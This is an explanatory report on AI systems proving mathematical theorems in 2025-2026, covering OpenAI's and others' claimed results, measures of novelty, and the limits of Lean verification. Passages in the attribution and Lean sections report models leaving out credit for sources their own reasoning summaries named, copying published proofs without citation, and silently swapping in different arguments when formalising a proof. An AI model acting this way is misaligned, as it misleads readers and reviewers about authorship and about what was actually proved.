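Here ∇f is the gradient of the function f. For friction constants larger than 3, researchers had already proved that the ball settles down, by showing that certain integrals are finite. That method fails at exactly 3, where Jang and Ryu suspect the integrals may be infinite. Their proof avoids them:

- Let f* be the minimum value and z any point where f reaches it. The energy E_z = t²(f(X) − f*) + ½|tX′ + 2(X − z)|² never increases, as earlier researchers had shown. It is never negative either, so it approaches a limit.
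- Suppose X keeps returning close to two minimum points, a and b. Subtract E_b from E_a. The terms containing f and |X′|² cancel.
- Write d for |X − a|² − |X − b|². What remains is td′ + 2d = H, where H = E_a − E_b approaches a limit.
- Multiplying by t shows that the derivative of t²d is tH, and it follows that d approaches half the limit of H.
- When X is near a, d is close to −|a − b|². When X is near b, d is close to +|a − b|². Since d has only one limit, a and b must be the same point.

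The decisive step is the subtraction, which Ryu and several other specialists had missed. It uses an energy function already known in the field, so it counts as an application on the six-level scale.

OpenAI's *How GPT‑5 helped mathematician Ernest Ryu solve a 40-year-old open problem* (2025) reports that finding the solution took about twelve hours over three days and nearly a dozen approaches. About 80% of the model's arguments were wrong. Jang and Ryu discarded those, kept a list of facts they trusted, and decided when to move on from an approach. When an idea looked new, even if only partly right, they extracted the main point and asked the model to develop it.

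The two accounts differ on who finished the proof. OpenAI says the turning point was a suggestion to restructure the equations, which was incorrect as written and which Ryu developed rigorously himself. Jang and Ryu say ChatGPT produced the final argument.

The model then adapted the proof to Nesterov's actual method, which moves in steps. Jang and Ryu think they could have done this themselves in a day or two. Boţ, Fadili and Nguyen made the same adaptation independently after seeing Ryu's first announcement. But GPT-5 and its successors fail when asked to prove the step-by-step version directly. The decision to start with the continuous version, a common strategy in the field, was therefore an important human contribution.

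Jang and Ryu later found that GPT-5 Pro could prove the continuous version from a single prompt, succeeding on the third try. The prompt suggested considering pairs of possible limit points. They call this hint mild, but by Gowers's measure it gives away a good part of the idea. The proof they print also appears to have a gap. It relies on one of the integrals being finite, an estimate they say existing techniques cannot supply. The model derived this estimate by treating a quantity as bounded below, although the quantity includes a subtracted integral that might grow without limit. The equation for d can be used to repair the argument.

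Jang and Ryu had already missed one error of this kind. An early version of their paper also claimed partial results for friction constants between 1 and 3. They withdrew those results after finding a mistake in an AI-generated argument, which they had checked less carefully because it was not part of their main result.

Lean can take over much of this checking. In *A Domain-Specific Harness for End-to-End Automation of Optimization Research*, Kim, Ryu and Das Gupta (2026) combine a numerical search for good methods with language models that look for a formula and a convergence proof. Lean checks the proof, and people interpret the result and write it up.

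### Does more data always help?

Some standard learning methods make worse predictions, on average, when they receive one more data point. In 2019 researchers posed the open problem of finding methods that never do this. In December 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 had proved such guarantees for maximum-likelihood estimation, which picks the parameters that make the observed data most probable.

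In the simplest case, the data come from a normal distribution with mean zero and unknown variance. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is the average of the squared observations. The error is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution to the estimated one, which is the average extra penalty for predicting with the wrong distribution. By the theorem, the expected error is smaller with n + 1 observations than with n whenever n ≥ 3.

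One can prove this case by calculating the expected error exactly:

½[2/(n − 2) + ψ(n/2) − log(n/2)]

The digamma function ψ is a standard function related to factorials. The formula gives about 0.82 for three observations, 0.36 for four and 0.07 for ten. The total doesn't obviously always fall, because the first term decreases with n while the other two together increase towards zero, but calculus shows that the first term always falls faster than the others rise. This is again an application, using tools that statisticians know well to reach a target that people had set.

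### Small steps in complexity proofs

Complexity theorists often prove that a problem is hard by translating a known hard problem into it. The translation replaces each constraint with a small structure called a gadget, and a better gadget can give a stronger theorem. A computer can score gadgets, so AlphaEvolve can search for them.

In 2025 Google researchers used AlphaEvolve on MAX-4-CUT, the problem of dividing the points of a network into four groups so that as many connections as possible run between different groups. Earlier work had shown that it is NP-hard to guarantee more than 98.83% of the maximum, which means that no efficient algorithm can do so unless P = NP. AlphaEvolve's gadget lowered the figure to 98.7%. People had already proved the theorem that turns a gadget into a hardness result.

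In a September 2025 blog post, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson described how GPT-5 helped him and Freek Witteveen study the limits of quantum proof systems. They needed to know how close the largest eigenvalue of a matrix E(θ) could come to 1 as θ varied. GPT-5's first answer was wrong, and Aaronson explained why. Within about half an hour, the model suggested studying the trace of (I − E(θ))⁻¹. This trace is the sum of 1/(1 − λ) over all the eigenvalues λ, so it becomes very large when any of them approaches 1, and it is easier to analyse than the largest eigenvalue. Aaronson thought that he and Witteveen could have solved the problem themselves in a week or two.

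### OpenAI's August results

By August 2026, AI systems were proving whole theorems in complexity theory. The ten results that OpenAI announced that month included one on quantum parallel repetition, which concerns games where a referee questions two players who can't communicate and whose chance of winning is below 1. If they play n copies at once, each player sees all n of their questions before answering any, so they can coordinate their answers across the copies. Ran Raz proved that the chance of winning every copy nevertheless falls exponentially with n. For players who share quantum entanglement, Henry Yuen proved a weaker, polynomial decline in 2016, and OpenAI's Astra proved the exponential one.

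In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) presumed the proof was correct, partly because it had a Lean version, but he had not yet checked or understood it. He says the proof starts where his own paper stopped and overcomes the limits of his strategy using techniques that operator theorists probably know. That description fits recombination. A month earlier, he had given the problem to GPT-5.5, which made little progress.

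Astra also proved that it is hard to find even roughly the closest point of a lattice to a given target, a problem related to post-quantum cryptography. Its third result is about the permanent, which has the same terms as the determinant of a matrix but with every minus sign changed to a plus. Astra proved that arithmetic formulas for the permanent of an n by n matrix need a size of at least about n⁴/log n. This is progress, but the bound is still far below what specialists expect, which is that the true size grows faster than any power of n. OpenAI estimates that the tokens needed to find all ten solutions would cost about $2,000.

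### The Unique Games Conjecture

OpenAI's October release contains larger claims. In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) surveyed 38 of the release's 372 families. He had an AI system read each one, so his judgements of novelty are provisional.

One of these families includes a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture concerns networks in which each point is given a colour from a fixed set. Each connection has a rule that uses the colour at one end to determine the colour required at the other. If all the rules can hold at once, it is easy to find a colouring that satisfies them. One can choose a colour for one point, follow the rules outwards, and start again with another colour if they clash.

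The conjecture is that the problem becomes hard as soon as a few rules have to fail. In the version covered by the claimed proof from OpenAI's model, for any small ε and δ there is a number of colours for which it is NP-hard to distinguish cases where some colouring satisfies at least a fraction 1 − ε of the rules from cases where no colouring satisfies more than a fraction δ. A proof would identify the best efficient algorithm for a large family of problems about satisfying as many constraints as possible.

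The proof relies heavily on earlier work by Khot, Dor Minzer and Muli Safra. Xie considers its main gadget new. The gadget uses a nonlinear function on strings of bits and randomly changes its input. The changes rarely affect the function's output, but any sufficiently rich family of linear functions detects them with probability at least 1/8. An honest strategy can therefore pass the test, while an existing theorem deals with other strategies. In 2018 Boaz Barak and two colleagues proposed more complicated tests for the same purpose but could not fit them into a full proof.

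The model's reasoning summary records that it took up the conjecture as a subgoal while working on a different problem.

### Faster matrix multiplication without an algorithm

The matrix multiplication exponent ω is the smallest number for which n by n matrices can be multiplied in roughly n^ω steps. Strassen's method with seven multiplications gives an upper bound of 2.81 on ω, and AlphaEvolve's scheme for 4×4 matrices gives 2.79. Much more elaborate methods had already lowered the bound to 2.371177. OpenAI's model produced a 13-page claimed proof that lowers it to 9/4, or 2.25.

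Its proof doesn't construct a practical algorithm. Strassen showed that one can find the long-run cost of tasks like matrix multiplication by considering every consistent way of measuring their size. To bound ω, it is therefore enough to bound what each measure assigns to matrix multiplication. The proof does this by comparing it with multiplying polynomials:

- For a given measure, let 3t be the exponent that it assigns to matrix multiplication.
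- Two polynomials with a coefficients each need only 2a − 1 multiplications: evaluate both at 2a − 1 points, multiply the values, and reconstruct the answer. So the size of this task, suitably normalised, is at most (2a − 1)^(1/t).
- A new inequality based on entropy shows that the same size is at least a^(4/3).
- For large a, both can hold only if 1/t is at least 4/3. Then 3t is at most 9/4.

Xie classifies this as a new way to prove a bound on ω, although he notes that the manuscript follows a recent template by Alman and Li without citing it.

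The release also claims that randomness is never essential for programs with very little memory, a statement known as L = BPL, and gives a new lower bound for a simple type of three-layer circuit. Xie says he has used a lemma from the circuit proof to obtain bounds for any fixed number of layers of at least three. That would be an early case of reuse, but he has left the proof to a separate paper.

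### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

On 26 October OpenAI and Anthropic each claimed that one of its models had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). ETH concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving at most three of the variables. Trying every choice takes about 2ⁿ steps, and the best earlier algorithms took about 1.3ⁿ. ETH is the conjecture that, for some fixed c above 1, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least cⁿ steps in the worst case.

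UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* says OpenAI's algorithm counts all the satisfying choices exactly, in subexponential time and with modest memory. It works for conditions of any fixed length, not only three. The algorithm is still slower than polynomial time, so it neither settles whether P = NP nor conflicts with a proof that unique games are NP-hard. It may also have no practical use. *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026) reports that Anthropic's algorithm beats brute force only above 10^10000 variables, though this figure needs confirmation.

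Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that OpenAI's model found the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) on 16 October and that the company checked it in Lean the next day. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who helped formulate ETH, are organising an independent review with Ryan Williams of MIT. They said their participation does not certify the proof, and they asked OpenAI for all the raw data, which it agreed to publish. *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026) described the outcome as still open on 7 November. On 28 November, Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reported a simpler refutation.

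| Claim | Lean proof | Review by specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential quantum parallel repetition | Yes | Yuen presumed it correct in August, before checking it |
| Unique Games Conjecture | Yes, for the full statement | Not peer-reviewed when Xie surveyed it in October |
| ω ≤ 9/4 | Yes, for complex numbers | Not peer-reviewed when Xie surveyed it in October |
| L = BPL | Yes | Not peer-reviewed when Xie surveyed it in October |
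| ETH is false | Yes, from both companies | Independent review under way in November |

Xie did not run the Lean code himself. A Lean proof may also differ from the paper it accompanies. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* notes that OpenAI's Lean version gives a slightly weaker time bound than its ETH manuscript, though still strong enough to refute the hypothesis. Hindustan Times reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found a larger mismatch in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, and that the code and the paper may contain different proofs.

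### Known targets and changed beliefs

Ryu's problem had a stated target and a set of standard tools. Researchers had observed for decades that Nesterov's method was stable, so the proof confirmed what they expected. A proof of the Unique Games Conjecture would also mostly confirm an existing view, despite its new gadget. Opinion had shifted by 2018, when *New series of proofs toward proving the Unique Games Conjecture* quoted Barak, until then a prominent doubter, as seeing "very strong evidence" for the conjecture. The bound on ω moves in the direction specialists expected, but by a method that does not require finding an algorithm.

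The refutation of ETH would change what the field believes. Many papers argue that a problem is hard because a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for 3-SAT. If ETH is false, those arguments remain valid but no longer show that their problems are hard. NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory* reports that Daniel Lokshtanov of the University of California, Santa Barbara, expects about 50 of his papers to become irrelevant or need another look.

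Such a change does not necessarily require a deep new idea. Williams had publicly doubted ETH for years, and he told AFP that he felt vindicated (The Standard, *Shock, vindication, regret*, 2026). If the simpler refutation is correct, the main obstacle may have been that too few people were looking for a refutation, as with unit distances.

In August OpenAI listed a paper by Saha, Xu and Ye among the work inspired by its unit distance proof. They show that, assuming a stronger form of ETH, finding the two points farthest apart in a set takes quadratic time when the dimension is large enough. OpenAI's October algorithm would refute that stronger form too, which would reopen the question of how fast those points can be found.

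## How original do mathematicians judge the ideas to be?

The specialists who commented on OpenAI's unit distance proof in May 2026 agreed that it was excellent work. Timothy Gowers would have recommended it without hesitation to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, and thought no earlier AI proof had come close. The specialists agreed less about how new its idea was. A paper can merit publication in a leading journal for settling an important question, even with known tools.

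### Verdicts from May to November 2026

Arul Shankar rated the proof's originality the highest among the contributors to Alon and colleagues' companion paper. He thinks it shows that AI models can have "original ingenious ideas" and carry them out. Noga Alon, a combinatorialist, found the answer surprising and the use of number theory elegant and clever.

Thomas Bloom was less surprised once he learned that the result was a counterexample, and less still when he saw that the construction was a natural, though far from trivial, generalisation of Erdős's grid. He still rated the problem very highly. A month earlier he had put it on a list of the top ten Erdős problems, and he had not expected AI to solve any of them so soon. He gave a qualified yes to the question of whether the proof taught mathematicians something new, because it shows that number theory has more to offer discrete geometry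 than they had suspected.

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, called the unit distance proof the first autonomous AI result that he found exciting in itself, not only as a sign of what was coming. His assessment had changed. *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (Castelvecchi, 2026), a *Nature* feature that does not mention the proof, describes Litt as relatively unimpressed by AI's results so far. He called April's solution to Problem 1196 "reasonably interesting", while Jared Lichtman compared it to a chess opening that people had overlooked because of their aesthetics and conventions. Litt already thought highly of AI's potential, and was puzzled that systems with superhuman knowledge of mathematics were not yet making big discoveries.

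Mathematicians were less impressed by the Navier–Stokes proof in September. In an article in The Straits Times, Benjamin Antieau said that the AI had followed a human programme, and Mohammed Abouzaid said that AI was still not making the kind of creative leap that produces new mathematics. Abouzaid said this before OpenAI's October release and the Riemann proof, so he was not judging either.

The October release included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which rules out zeros of the zeta function too far from the line where Riemann conjectured they lie. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, Jonathan Keating of the University of Oxford says he never expected to see it proved in his lifetime. But he also says people had already toyed with many of its ideas and never managed to put them together, which makes the proof recombination on the six-level scale.

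Keating's first impression was that the full Riemann proof used "completely different ingredients". His Oxford colleague James Maynard said it was too early to tell how much was a deep conceptual breakthrough and how much relied on existing techniques. Maynard's caution is easier to defend, since nobody had yet worked through the 17 million lines of code, which came without a readable explanation. His view also leaves open whether Terence Tao was right to expect a new type of mathematics or a new connection.

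The mathematician Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggests that the proof may be mathematics' "Move 37" moment. Move 37 was played by Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and it astonished professional players. They could see at once what the move was and how it differed from normal play, but mathematicians can't yet make that comparison for the Riemann proof.

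It is hard to find a specialist who says the Riemann proof changed their mind about AI's originality. Kevin Buzzard, who was sceptical in late 2025, comes closest. A year later he was helping to verify the proof, but he told Hindustan Times that mathematicians knew it was correct without knowing what it was. Steven Strogatz of Cornell University gave Alpöge much of the credit. In a press report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, he compared the collaboration to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse.

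### Missing attribution

A proof that doesn't credit its sources looks more original than it is. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, Melanie Matchett Wood said that she and her colleagues had found ideas in the literature that were very similar to those in the unit distance proof but uncredited there. She said it would be "professional malpractice" if a human author had known those results and left them out.

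Referees in First Proof's second round found the same problem. According to Porto, some systems solved problems by translating a published proof line by line, down to its terminology and notation, without citing it. A human reviewer would have flagged this as plagiarism. First Proof's rules did not allow referees to fail a correct proof for missing citations, so the number of passes doesn't show how often this happened.

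The most serious accusation came in August, after OpenAI announced its ten results. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports two complaints:

- **Sphere packing.** Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University said that the proof depended on an argument from a 2016 paper that he had written with a collaborator, and that OpenAI's paper presented the argument as its own. He called the omissions systematic and said they pointed to research misconduct.
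- **Sofic groups.** A group is sofic if simpler groups can approximate it in a certain way, and mathematicians had long wondered whether every group is. OpenAI's paper establishes that at least one is not. Francesco Fournier-Facio of Cambridge and his colleagues found that the key step combined ideas from papers of 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the later paper, nevertheless described the result as creative as well as elementary.

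OpenAI's press release claimed that there had been no progress on the main results for at least a decade, but the company later corrected this wording. Fournier-Facio blamed the publicity, and thought that OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to attribute the ideas in the paper itself. The company replied that it took responsibility for the correctness of the results and was meeting the standards generally expected of human mathematicians. It promised small updates to the paper that week.

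Readers can test part of Miller's accusation by comparing the two papers, but showing that anyone deliberately left out the credit is much harder. OpenAI's statement, as quoted, doesn't explain how the omission happened. A model might reinvent an argument, or reproduce one from its training data without identifying the source.

There is better evidence for several of the October manuscripts, which Xie compared with the summaries of the model's reasoning that OpenAI released. One manuscript concerns the Vlasov–Maxwell equations, which describe charged particles moving in the electromagnetic field they create. Its reasoning summary cites related work by Cheverry and Ibrahim six times, but the paper never mentions them. A manuscript about spin glasses, a type of disordered magnet, likewise leaves out two earlier works that its summary names. Both manuscripts therefore failed to credit work that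 the model had identified.

These omissions can change how original a proof seems. A reader who doesn't know the papers of 2016 and 2019 could take the construction of a non-sofic group for a new technique that ended a long period without progress, although those papers make it look like a creative recombination of two recent ideas.

### Xie's survey of 38 families

Xie also made the broadest attempt so far to sort new ideas from old ones in AI proofs. For each of 38 families from the October release, a separate AI reading usually picked out up to three devices, traced how the proof used them and looked for precedents. It then assigned grades:

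- *New* means that the reading found no precedent, even if the parts are classical.
- *New combination* means that the ingredients are known but their combination or use appears to be new.
- *Incremental* means a refinement of an established technique.
- *Unclear* means that the evidence did not support a definite grade.

Xie gives no totals, because many families received mixed verdicts. In his summary tables, one family is incremental and nine are plain combinations. The other 28 contain at least one element graded as new or close to new in the readings. These verdicts are much more favourable than those on the counterexamples to randomly chosen conjectures, which were mostly off-the-shelf, but Xie chose families whose problems were famous.

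The survey's recurring pattern is the use of established methods in new settings:

| Claimed result | Older ingredient | Verdict of the AI reading |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson's group F is not amenable | A 1983 theorem about maps without near-fixed points | New use, leaning new |
| The zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8 | Theory of cubic theta functions, from 1977 | Combination, leaning new |
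| Chowla's conjecture about the factors of pairs of numbers | A 2009 theorem about simple circuits | Combination, bordering on new |
| Mahler's conjectures about the volumes of convex bodies | A geometric map from 2019 | One new identity, the rest combination |

The proof about Thompson's group F, a much-studied infinite group, shows what such a transfer involves. A group is amenable if it has finite subsets that barely change when one multiplies all their elements by a generator of the group. The older ingredient, due to Benyamini and Sternfeld, is a map f from an infinite-dimensional ball to itself that moves every point by at least some fixed distance. The argument runs roughly as follows:

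1. Suppose that F is amenable, and take one of these nearly unchanging subsets.
2. Label each element with a point of the ball, obtained by applying f to the average of the labels of certain other elements.
3. Amenability forces these averages to agree. But then f would have to leave some point almost where it was, which it never does. So F is not amenable.

The 1983 theorem does not involve groups, and the AI reading found no earlier use of it for this purpose. If the proof is correct, someone who knew both subjects could have found it decades ago, but the connection may still not have been obvious.

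Xie found no new foundational theory comparable to motives or perfectoid spaces, two frameworks from arithmetic geometry. This agrees with Abouzaid's judgment, but it is weak evidence about what AI can do, because the release consists of solutions to particular problems and the readers looked for techniques within proofs.

The reliability of the grades depends on the AI system's searches. For some families, it made no fresh search and relied partly on information it already had. Keating's opinion is one outside check on the grades. He found familiar ideas in the quasi-Riemann proof, which the AI system classed as a combination that leaned towards new.

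### Novelty scores based on Lean

Two other projects try to measure novelty automatically. *Proof Perplexity* (Das and Banerjee, 2026) gives each step of a Lean proof two scores. The first is high if an automated prover can rebuild the step with little compute from Mathlib and the steps before it. The second is high if the step's structure is typical of some area of Mathlib. The step's overall score, α, is the lower of the two, so a step is surprising if either score is low. Its surprise is −log α, and the proof's perplexity is the exponential of the average surprise, weighted by step size.

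The method was applied to a single proof, Claude's August result that more than two thirds of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros lie on the line predicted by the Riemann hypothesis. The proof scored 388 on a scale from 1 to 501, and steps making up 96% of its size counted as highly surprising. One of these steps was an inequality that Anthropic had identified as the proof's new ingredient. The prover rebuilt the inequality with 13 units of work, compared with 150 in the original, but the inequality's structure was unlike anything in Mathlib.

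This agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because the method marked 85% of all the steps as highly surprising. One was an inequality that John von Neumann proved in 1937, which received the maximum surprise score only because nobody had added it to Mathlib. Weighting the steps by size distorts the result further, since a technical step about the derivative of an integral counts over 400,000 times as much as the inequality that Anthropic considered new. Das and Banerjee warn that their figure shows how much of a proof the prover could not recover from Mathlib, not how many new ideas the proof contains.

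Porto's program, AViD, starts from an ordinary paper and has a language model translate its theorems into Lean. It then applies up to three tests:

1. Is the theorem already in Mathlib or in two databases that together hold about 17 million published statements?
2. Can any of six automatic Lean commands prove it?
3. How many of the results used in its proof also appear in the proof of a similar theorem?

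The second test can label a discovery trivial because it is easy to prove now, even if it was once hard. One of the six commands has a built-in shortcut for proving that √2 is irrational, so AViD would have labelled this famous ancient discovery trivial. Porto had to switch the command off for statements about irrational numbers.

To evaluate the program, Porto collected 33 papers that their authors had withdrawn because someone else had already published the result. AViD could not read seven of them, and it never used the third test on real papers because it translated only their statements. Porto presents a list of obstacles, rather than a success rate, as the main finding. A translation can compile in Lean without matching the original theorem. The earlier publications were often too old to be in the databases. The preprint server also deletes a paper's source files when its authors withdraw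 it, which makes the test hard to repeat.

### Proof style in Euclid

*AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, November 2026) compared AI proofs with human ones. The researchers had models prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements* in order, using only earlier definitions, axioms and propositions. Claude Opus 4.6 did three runs, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did one each. The human proofs came from Thomas Heath's English translation.

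The researchers measured the overlap between two proofs' citations by dividing the number of results both cite by the number at least one cites. If one proof cites three results, the other cites four and they share two, the similarity is 2/5, or 0.4. The average similarity was 0.68 between two Opus runs and 0.37 between an AI proof and Heath's. About 40% of the AI citations were to definitions and axioms, compared with 13% of Heath's. Li and colleagues conclude that AI tends to build arguments from first principles, where a human author would cite a later, more established result.

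Some of this difference arises because Euclid leaves many definitions uncited, while the researchers asked the models to list everything they used. About 68% of the Opus proofs followed Euclid's route at a different level of detail, and another 5% had exactly the same citations. The remaining 27% took a different route. This share rose from 10% for the propositions with the shortest human proofs to 69% for those with the longest. A different route may not be new, since people have been finding alternative proofs of Euclid's theorems for more than 2,000 years.

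The 0.68 figure also compares one model with itself. The study reports that different models resemble each other more than they resemble Heath, but it includes only one human text. Two human authors working separately might differ from each other as much as the models differ from Heath.

### Would human proofs score higher?

None of these measurements shows that human proofs are more original, because nobody has applied the same tests to a comparable set of human papers. A large share of good human proofs would probably count as combinations in Xie's readings too. Vitali Milman's celebrated proof of Dvoretzky's theorem, for example, joined two known results. Litt compares the unit distance proof with Dvir's proof of the finite field Kakeya conjecture and Huang's proof of the sensitivity conjecture, which both settled well-known problems with short, clever arguments. People also duplicate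 earlier work without realising it, as the withdrawn papers in Porto's test set show.

In a fair comparison, specialists would grade AI and human proofs of equally prominent problems without seeing the authors' names. They would judge each proof by what mathematicians knew when it appeared. Das and Banerjee describe a rival measure, PriorProof, that similarly compares each proof with an older version of Mathlib, so a proof can count as new for its time even if its method later became common.

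Gowers's measure of difficulty applies equally to people and machines. If an expert needs a hint of k bits to find a proof, and then time t to complete it, Gowers suggests measuring the difficulty by something like 2^k + t, because the expert could try all 2^k possibilities without the hint. For example, a ten-bit hint would save the expert from trying up to 1,024 possibilities.

This formula needs to account for how surprising a hint is. The hint "look for a counterexample" carries one bit if an expert thinks a conjecture is equally likely to be true or false, but about 4.3 bits (−log₂ 0.05) if the expert sees only a 5% chance that the conjecture is false. By this measure, the unit distance proof was harder to find than its short list of hints suggests, because almost everyone believed Erdős's conjecture.

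Gowers expects that any advantage people keep over machines will be a matter of degree, in that they will find some kinds of proof more efficiently. In May he bet that AI would soon solve many problems that couldn't easily be dismissed as having been easier than they looked. Testing that bet with his own measure would require experts who don't yet know the proof, and few of them remain within days of a famous result.

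## Does a proof that few people understand supply insight?

Mathematicians know that the Riemann proof is correct, but they do not yet know how it works. In the past, they usually learned both together, because whoever found a proof had to follow it. Now they often know that a proof is correct without understanding it, so it helps to distinguish three things a proof can provide: certainty that a theorem is true, an explanation of why it is true, and a method that works on other problems.

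A proof can supply an explanation or a reusable technique as well as certainty, as a small theorem about matrices shows. If a square table of real numbers, A, is symmetric, meaning that the entry in row i and column j equals the entry in row j and column i, then the diagonal entries of A² never add up to a negative number. One proof multiplies out A² and finds that the total is the sum of the squares of all the entries of A. Another first rotates the coordinates so that every entry off the diagonal becomes zero, and finds that the total is the sum of the squares of the entries that remain. Both proofs make the theorem equally certain, but the first explains it more directly, and the second uses a technique that solves many other problems about symmetric matrices. Someone who knows only that a computer accepted a proof has the certainty without the explanation or the technique.

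### What a Lean check guarantees

When Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms that the code uses. Cook (2026) points out in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* that such proofs were extremely tedious to produce until very recently, whereas OpenAI released a Lean version of its Navier–Stokes proof with the paper. But a Lean check does not show that the formal statement means what people intended, or that the paper gives the same argument as the code.

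*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows how translating a statement into Lean can change its meaning. Let n be the smallest natural number for which x + y = n has no solution in natural numbers. There is no such n, because x = n and y = 0 is always a solution. But Lean's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. A translation that uses this function therefore compiles with n = 0, and Lean accepts theorems about n even though no such number exists.

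Large translation projects have also had problems. In spring 2026 Meta claimed to have translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean. It said it had formalized 56% of the target statements in one textbook, but Jack McCarthy examined the code and could not find a formalized statement without a fatal error. Meta had relied mainly on other AI systems to check that the translations kept their meaning.

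Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can decide in every case whether a definition like the one above refers to anything. This limit concerns the hardest cases, so we can't infer from it how often the translation of an ordinary paper goes wrong. The risk of mistranslation is small for the Riemann hypothesis because people added its formal statement to Mathlib before anyone had a proof.

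A mismatch between the paper and the code is harder to notice. Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof of a true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The proof factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial equals 1. The model returned a valid proof that used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they gave it the rotation proof of the matrix theorem, it returned the proof that multiplies out A². Such a system revises its code until Lean accepts it, whether or not the code still follows the original argument.

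### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper and its code

Hansen's team then compared passages of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper with the Lean code, and described two mismatches in detail.

One is in an estimate for the equation Nφ = F, where F is a known periodic function of two variables and N measures how fast the unknown function φ changes in a fixed direction. The estimate limits the size of φ and its first m derivatives. For this the paper uses m + 4 derivatives of F, while the code uses m + 5. A reader can check the paper's version by hand:

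- Split F into waves with frequencies k. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, the size of each wave is at most a constant divided by |k|^(m+4).
- Solving the equation multiplies this by at most a constant times |k|, and taking m derivatives multiplies it by up to |k|^m.
- That leaves terms of size 1/|k|³, whose sum over all frequencies in two dimensions is finite.

The code arranges for terms of size 1/|k|⁴ instead, which costs another derivative. This mismatch looks harmless.

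The other mismatch is in the proof that two solutions of the same problem must be the same flow. OpenAI needs this result to rule out a well-behaved alternative to the flow that blows up. The paper and the code use different inequalities to limit a term that involves the pressure. The paper's limit depends on the size of the difference between the two flows. The code's limit also depends on how quickly that difference varies from place to place, because the code replaces a theorem that the paper cites with a simpler fact and an additional derivative.

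According to Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein*, the team noticed the discrepancy only after two weeks of detailed checking, and OpenAI has confirmed it. Hindustan Times reports OpenAI's explanation that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim the paper is wrong, and Hansen thinks the code contains a solution. Two mismatches in supporting estimates also don't show that the central constructions differ.

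Even so, the study weakens a common claim about such proofs. Scientific American wrote that certification in Lean "all but guarantees" the correctness of OpenAI's proof. That is fair for the theorem, but the certificate covers only the code. Referees still need to check the paper, which is what people hope to learn from. Few people will read the code. The set theorist Karagila (2026), for example, does not intend to read the Lean proof that accompanies an OpenAI paper in his own field.

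### What readers have learned so far

Two weeks after the announcement, NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians believed the Navier–Stokes proof but had learned very little from it. James Maynard found it very difficult to extract any human understanding from the 166-page paper. Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the mathematicians behind the study of AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, complained that the paper doesn't explain which parts are important and which are routine. He thought it could help the field after "some serious re-writing". Tristan Buckmaster, a rival of OpenAI, called the paper terribly written, but he was also unhappy with the writing in his own rushed papers, which relied heavily on AI.

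Two weeks is a short time for such a paper. Laín-Sanclemente's later seminar notes already connect the proof with earlier work on layer cascades, so some understanding has followed. It is less clear what readers will learn from the hundreds of manuscripts OpenAI released in October. Goldberg (2026), in *Mathematics and AI*, expects the results to be true but leaves open whether the manuscripts contain any readable proofs that lead to understanding. A mathematician's essay in Nautilus (2026) calls most of the manuscripts incomprehensible to people, though it gives no count.

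On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, issued a declaration about these developments (reproduced in Tao 2026, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*). They argue that the solution of a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new insights, which other mathematicians then discussed, simplified and eventually put into textbooks. They consider solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for reaching understanding, and think mass-produced answers could harm that goal. If they are right, the solution of a famous problem is weaker evidence of insight than it used to be.

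In their declaration, the medallists warn that AI systems' ideas would never become "fully alive" without mathematicians willing to develop them, though they do not deny that the systems have ideas. The medallists have a professional stake in this, and they offer no data on how often AI proofs go unused. But not all of them are long-standing opponents of AI. Howlett (2026), in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*, notes that Tao had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI only a few months earlier.

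Cohn (2026), who works on sphere packing, gives a fuller argument in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, a guest post on Tao's blog. In software, technical debt is the later work that a quick solution creates. Cohn denies that machines could supply answers while people decide what to do with them, because people who lack understanding can't tell which questions they need to ask. He adds that other mathematicians have to work through a discovery before it adds much to human knowledge.

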